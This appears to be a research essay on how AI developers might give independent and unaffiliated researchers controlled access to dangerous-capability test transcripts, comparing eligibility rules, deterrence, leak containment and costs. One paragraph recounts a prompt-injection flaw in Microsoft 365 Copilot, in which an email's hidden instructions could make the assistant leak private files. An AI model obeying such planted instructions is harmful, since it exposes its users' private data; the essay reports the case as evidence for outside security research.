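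MATS, a nonprofit that runs research fellowships in AI safety, has better data on independent researchers. In early to mid-2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 29%, or about 21 people, were independently researching alignment, or how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Only 46% of alumni replied, so if none of the others were independent, the share would be about 13%. By 2026 MATS had trained 446 fellows. If between 13% and 29% of them worked independently, that would be roughly 60 to 130 people from one organisation. But these shares come from its earliest graduates, and employers in the field have hired many more people since.

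Only a fifth of respondents had a PhD, so even with a university job, many would probably rank too low to meet NIH's requirements.

Several funders make small grants to individuals. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, the Long-Term Future Fund gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, though it is reorganising and its payments may be late. Manifund, an online funding platform, made 234 grants in 2025 worth about $6 million, an average of about $26,000. A researcher who had to pay for the cheaper assessment under NIH's security standard, at about $12,400 a year, would spend nearly half of an average Manifund grant on it.

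Fellowships can be too short for a slow application process. The autumn 2026 MATS fellowship lasts ten weeks, while the US Census Bureau can take 12 to 24 weeks to answer an application. If a fellow applied on her first day to a data holder that slow, her fellowship would end before she got an answer.

### Five applicants and four rules

Suppose an American developer agrees to share transcripts of its dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. To decide who may read them, it could copy NIH's signature rule, Britain's accreditation of individuals, the permits in Europe's health data regulation, or Denmark's system of host institutions. Where the original rule favours people or places in Britain, the EU or Denmark, the developer's version would favour people or places in the United States.

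Five applicants want to check whether the developer ran its tests properly. The first is a researcher in the UK who lives on a personal grant. The second is a US nonprofit consisting of its two founders. The third is a two-year-old US nonprofit with six people: a director, an IT manager, a senior scientist and three experienced researchers who report to the scientist. The fourth is an independent researcher in India, and the fifth is a professor with a permanent post at a university in China. All five have suitable qualifications and a sound project.

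The results in the table are the author's own application of the four rules, not decisions by any data holder.

| Applicant | NIH-style signature | UK-style accreditation | Project-based permit | Host institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK researcher on a personal grant | Fail: no permanent employer | Conditional: must work in a secure room in the US | Conditional: the UK must qualify for access | Conditional: a US host must accept her |
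| Two-person US nonprofit | Fail: three roles, two people | Pass: no employer or minimum size required | Pass: any person or organisation may apply | Conditional: too small to be a host, so must find one |
| Six-person US nonprofit | Conditional: needs a plan to meet the security standard | Pass: no employer or minimum size required | Pass: any person or organisation may apply | Pass: large and old enough to be authorised itself |
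| Independent researcher in India | Fail: no permanent employer | Conditional: must work in a secure room in the US | Conditional: India must qualify for access | Conditional: a US host must accept him |
| University researcher in China | Fail: her university is in a "country of concern" | Conditional: must work in a secure room in the US | Conditional: China must qualify, and any security risk must be under control | Conditional: a US host must accept her |

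NIH's rule is the strictest for these five. It accepts only the six-person nonprofit, and only if that group can write a credible security plan. The Indian researcher would be eligible if an Indian university gave him a permanent senior post. The Chinese researcher already has a permanent senior post but would have to move to another country to be eligible.

Some of the conditional results are close to a fail. The Indian researcher would need a visa, a flight and somewhere to stay before he could read a transcript in an American secure room, which could use up much of a small grant. If the room were in a British institute, the UK researcher could take a train, but the Americans would have to fly. A permit might depend on an official decision about the applicant's whole country, which she could do little to influence.

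Under the host rule, access depends on whom the applicant knows. MATS might be a natural host for its fellows, since it already gives them mentors. But it takes about 120 people in each cohort, and under Denmark's penalties one careless fellow could stop all the others' work for a month. MATS would also have to decide whether to remain responsible for fellows after they left.

The affiliation condition in the Digital Services Act, which doesn't depend on where the applicant lives, would give different results. If the developer copied it, the Chinese professor might pass and both independent researchers would fail. Other laws, such as export controls, might still prevent the developer from sharing some transcripts with the professor.

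### When the university doesn't answer

Researchers at universities can also be held up after a company has approved them. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that offer academic or nonprofit researchers AI models or computing. Five restrict applications to certain types of institution. Two separate AI-assisted readings of the terms gave different counts of the programmes that leave liability unstated, one five and the other seven. Some programmes may therefore use affiliation mainly to filter applicants, without asking the institution to take much responsibility.

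Lavinda also describes trying to use an award of 25 places on a company's AI service for scientists. The university's policy required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring any AI tool, even a free one. Lavinda asked what approval the project needed, given that it would use only public or unrestricted research information. Eighteen days later, the university had sent an automated ticket but no decision.

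This is one case, reported by the applicant, and the university may have been working on it internally. But universities would face a harder question if a developer required them to sign for dangerous transcripts. A large university might have to work out which office could answer, while the director of the six-person nonprofit could decide that afternoon.

### Whether an individual can be deterred

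Supporters of the signature rule worry that an individual with few savings and one project has little to lose. This worry seems weaker for AI safety than for genetics. A geneticist may need only one dataset, but developers keep replacing their models, and a safety researcher will want to test the next one. If all the main developers honoured the same ban, a researcher caught leaking transcripts might have to change fields. Her funders could also stop paying her, and she might not find many others.

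The two-person nonprofit has more legal structure than the UK researcher but doesn't obviously have more to lose, since its founders would presumably fear the same ban. As at NIH, only a large institution's signature would add a much stronger deterrent.

None of this would deter someone who planned to leave the field anyway, or who leaked for money or a political cause, though the threat of prosecution might. Hurel and colleagues mention a former Google employee whom US authorities charged with economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. If the charges are true, working for a very large company that could dismiss him didn't stop him. A court might not treat every test transcript as a trade secret, however, and prosecuting someone abroad would be slower and less certain.

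Individuals may also be too easy to deter. The UK researcher has no legal department, so one letter from a developer's lawyers might persuade her to drop an embarrassing finding. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose a safe harbour much like the one Longpre and colleagues wanted. It would cover auditors as well as independent researchers, but not anyone who took or misused sensitive information.

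Under such a promise, a developer could punish the researcher for leaking a transcript but not for reporting that the test was badly designed. The promise would have to define a leak carefully, because otherwise the developer could claim that any quotation from an embarrassing transcript misused sensitive information.

All this is reasoning about incentives, and developers could check it by publishing breach figures for independent researchers.

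### Whether a leak can be traced or contained

The rules for genomic data work least well when applied to dangerous information that is short enough to memorise. A transcript might contain one paragraph that tells a biologist how to get past a difficult step in making a pathogen. She could read it in a supervised room, leave with no notes, and write it down later.

The room's records would show that she had opened the transcript, but other readers would have opened it too. The developer could give each reader a slightly different version, which might identify the source if someone posted the text word for word, but not if they paraphrased it.

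The other safeguards for genetic data have similar weaknesses. A signing official can confirm that an institution has destroyed a file, but not that a researcher has forgotten what was in it. Output checks are also harder for transcripts, because staff checking notes on a biological test would need the expertise to recognise a dangerous detail in an ordinary-looking sentence.

The harm from a leak depends on the material. Researchers can replace leaked test questions, though good ones are expensive to write. If a leaked transcript contains a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, the developer may be able to fix the weakness. But nobody can withdraw working instructions for making a pathogen once people have read them.

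Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation data as low risk overall. That rating may suit most transcripts but not those that contain working instructions, so it would make sense to sort the transcripts before deciding who may read them.

Suppose the developer has 1,000 transcripts, of which 30 contain instructions that could help someone cause serious harm. It could let accredited researchers read the other 970 in an enclave. For the 30, it could replace the dangerous steps with a short description and an independent expert's score. The UK researcher could then check whether the questions were sensible, whether the testers had switched the safeguards off, and whether they had scored similar answers consistently. She couldn't check the expert's scores, but a few specialists could after more thorough background checks.

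An institution's signature adds little protection for those 30 transcripts, because an employer can't inspect its staff's memories either. The threat of dismissal may discourage deliberate leaks, but an employer would probably never identify a leaker who used her own words.

Even ordinary files need basic security. In February 2023 Meta sent LLaMA, then a new AI model, to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues treat this as an accidental exposure. They also cite an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's AI open to anyone, with no sign that anybody misused it. Reviewing applicants more carefully would not have prevented that second exposure.

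### Whether exclusion loses findings that insiders would miss

AI developers have much data that outsiders can't see. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that independent checks of safety claims are nearly impossible without developers' records of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents and results of internal tests. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers and reviewed published studies. They found that insufficient access to models often limits research, and that the kind of access researchers need varies greatly by subject.

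Both works support giving outsiders more access, but neither shows that a person without an institution would notice something that a university or an established evaluator such as METR would miss.

There is good evidence that outsiders find real problems. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security Labs discovered a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that could make Copilot leak private files or messages when it processed the email. Microsoft had presumably not found the flaw itself. But the researchers belonged to an organisation, so the case supports outside research in general, not the admission of unaffiliated people.

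The evidence on independent researchers is thinner. A comment on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) lists Neel Nanda, who was then independent, among the people who wrote that year's top posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Others on the list worked at organisations such as DeepMind. His inclusion suggests that independent work could attract as much attention as work by insiders, but a popular post doesn't necessarily contain a finding that insiders would have missed.

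In the 2024 survey, 68% of MATS alumni had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people can publish without an institution. Such work doesn't show that someone needs restricted transcripts, but a developer can read it when assessing an applicant who has no academic post.

Small groups also sometimes become important. Apollo Research had about 19 staff in the 2025 headcount, and an alumnus told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the fellowship. If developers gave access only to established organisations, some new groups might never do the work they need to become established.

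A developer could test the value of unaffiliated readers. It could take some safe transcripts and add mistakes, for example by scoring some answers wrongly or including runs in which the safeguards were on when they should have been off. It could then give the same set to its own staff, an established evaluator and ten independent researchers, with equal time. If the independent researchers found mistakes that both other groups missed, the number of those mistakes would be a measure of what is lost by excluding them. If they found nothing extra, the developer would have some reason to use its limited reviewing time elsewhere, though ten people would be too few to be sure.

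### A mixed design

A developer could admit the UK researcher by dividing the five jobs that institutions usually do among several bodies. It would then not have to ask a university to vouch for her or rely only on her promise.

An identity service would check her passport and link her account to a physical security key, much as OpenAI already requires for its cybersecurity programme. An accrediting body that no developer controlled would examine her qualifications or past work, train her to handle dangerous information, and then test her. It would keep her name on a public register.

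A government institute could provide secure reading rooms and computers for several developers, which would cost less than having each company open its own rooms in every country. The developers should still pay for the rooms, since the material is theirs.

The researcher would sign the contract herself. A host or an insurer could share with her the cost of investigating a breach. A disciplinary panel could suspend her access to every participating developer's material, but it couldn't punish her for criticising a test. People outside the panel would hear any appeal.

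A committee would also review each project and decide how much of the transcripts she needed. She might need only accreditation and a reasonable research question to see the 970 safer transcripts. The committee would give only a few specialists access to the 30 dangerous ones, and would usually offer redacted versions first.

Both American nonprofits could qualify under this design, whatever their size. The Indian researcher could qualify too, but he would still have to travel unless an institute opened a room near him. The Chinese professor might meet every condition and still be refused on national security grounds. The committee could at least tell her that, so she wouldn't spend time looking for a host.

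Running the scheme would be expensive for individuals but cheap for the field's largest funders. If 100 people applied each year and two reviewers each spent a day on every application, reviewing would take 200 working days, or nearly one full-time job. Supervising two reading rooms, each open two days a week, would take most of another, and training, checking notes and discipline might take two more. At $150,000 per job, the four would cost $600,000 a year, or $6,000 per applicant. These figures are guesses to show the scale and leave out rent, software and insurance.

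If a specialist needed 15 minutes to sort each transcript, sorting 1,000 would add 250 hours of work, more than six weeks full-time. The developer would probably have to do most of this work itself, because sorting is meant to keep the worst material away from other people.

Few applicants could pay $6,000 from a $26,000 grant. Developers could pay a fixed annual fee that didn't depend on what researchers found. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, so $600,000 would be a small expense for it. The smaller funders couldn't easily take over the disciplinary work, because the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund each have about one full-time AI safety grantmaker.

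The most likely failure is that something goes undone because no body is clearly responsible for it. For example, the institute might notice someone else using the researcher's account and tell the developer but not the accrediting body, which would then keep her on its register. NIH and Cleveland State made a similar mistake with only two organisations involved when both kept approving Pesta's requests after scientists had warned them about him. Delay could be a more common problem. Lavinda's request reached the right department and still went 18 days without an answer, and an applicant to this scheme would need answers from several organisations.

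The committee that reviews projects should therefore be responsible for each application from beginning to end. It should decide by a deadline, give written reasons for any refusal, and keep one record that the other bodies must update within a day of learning of a problem. It would also need the power to suspend access immediately while it investigated.
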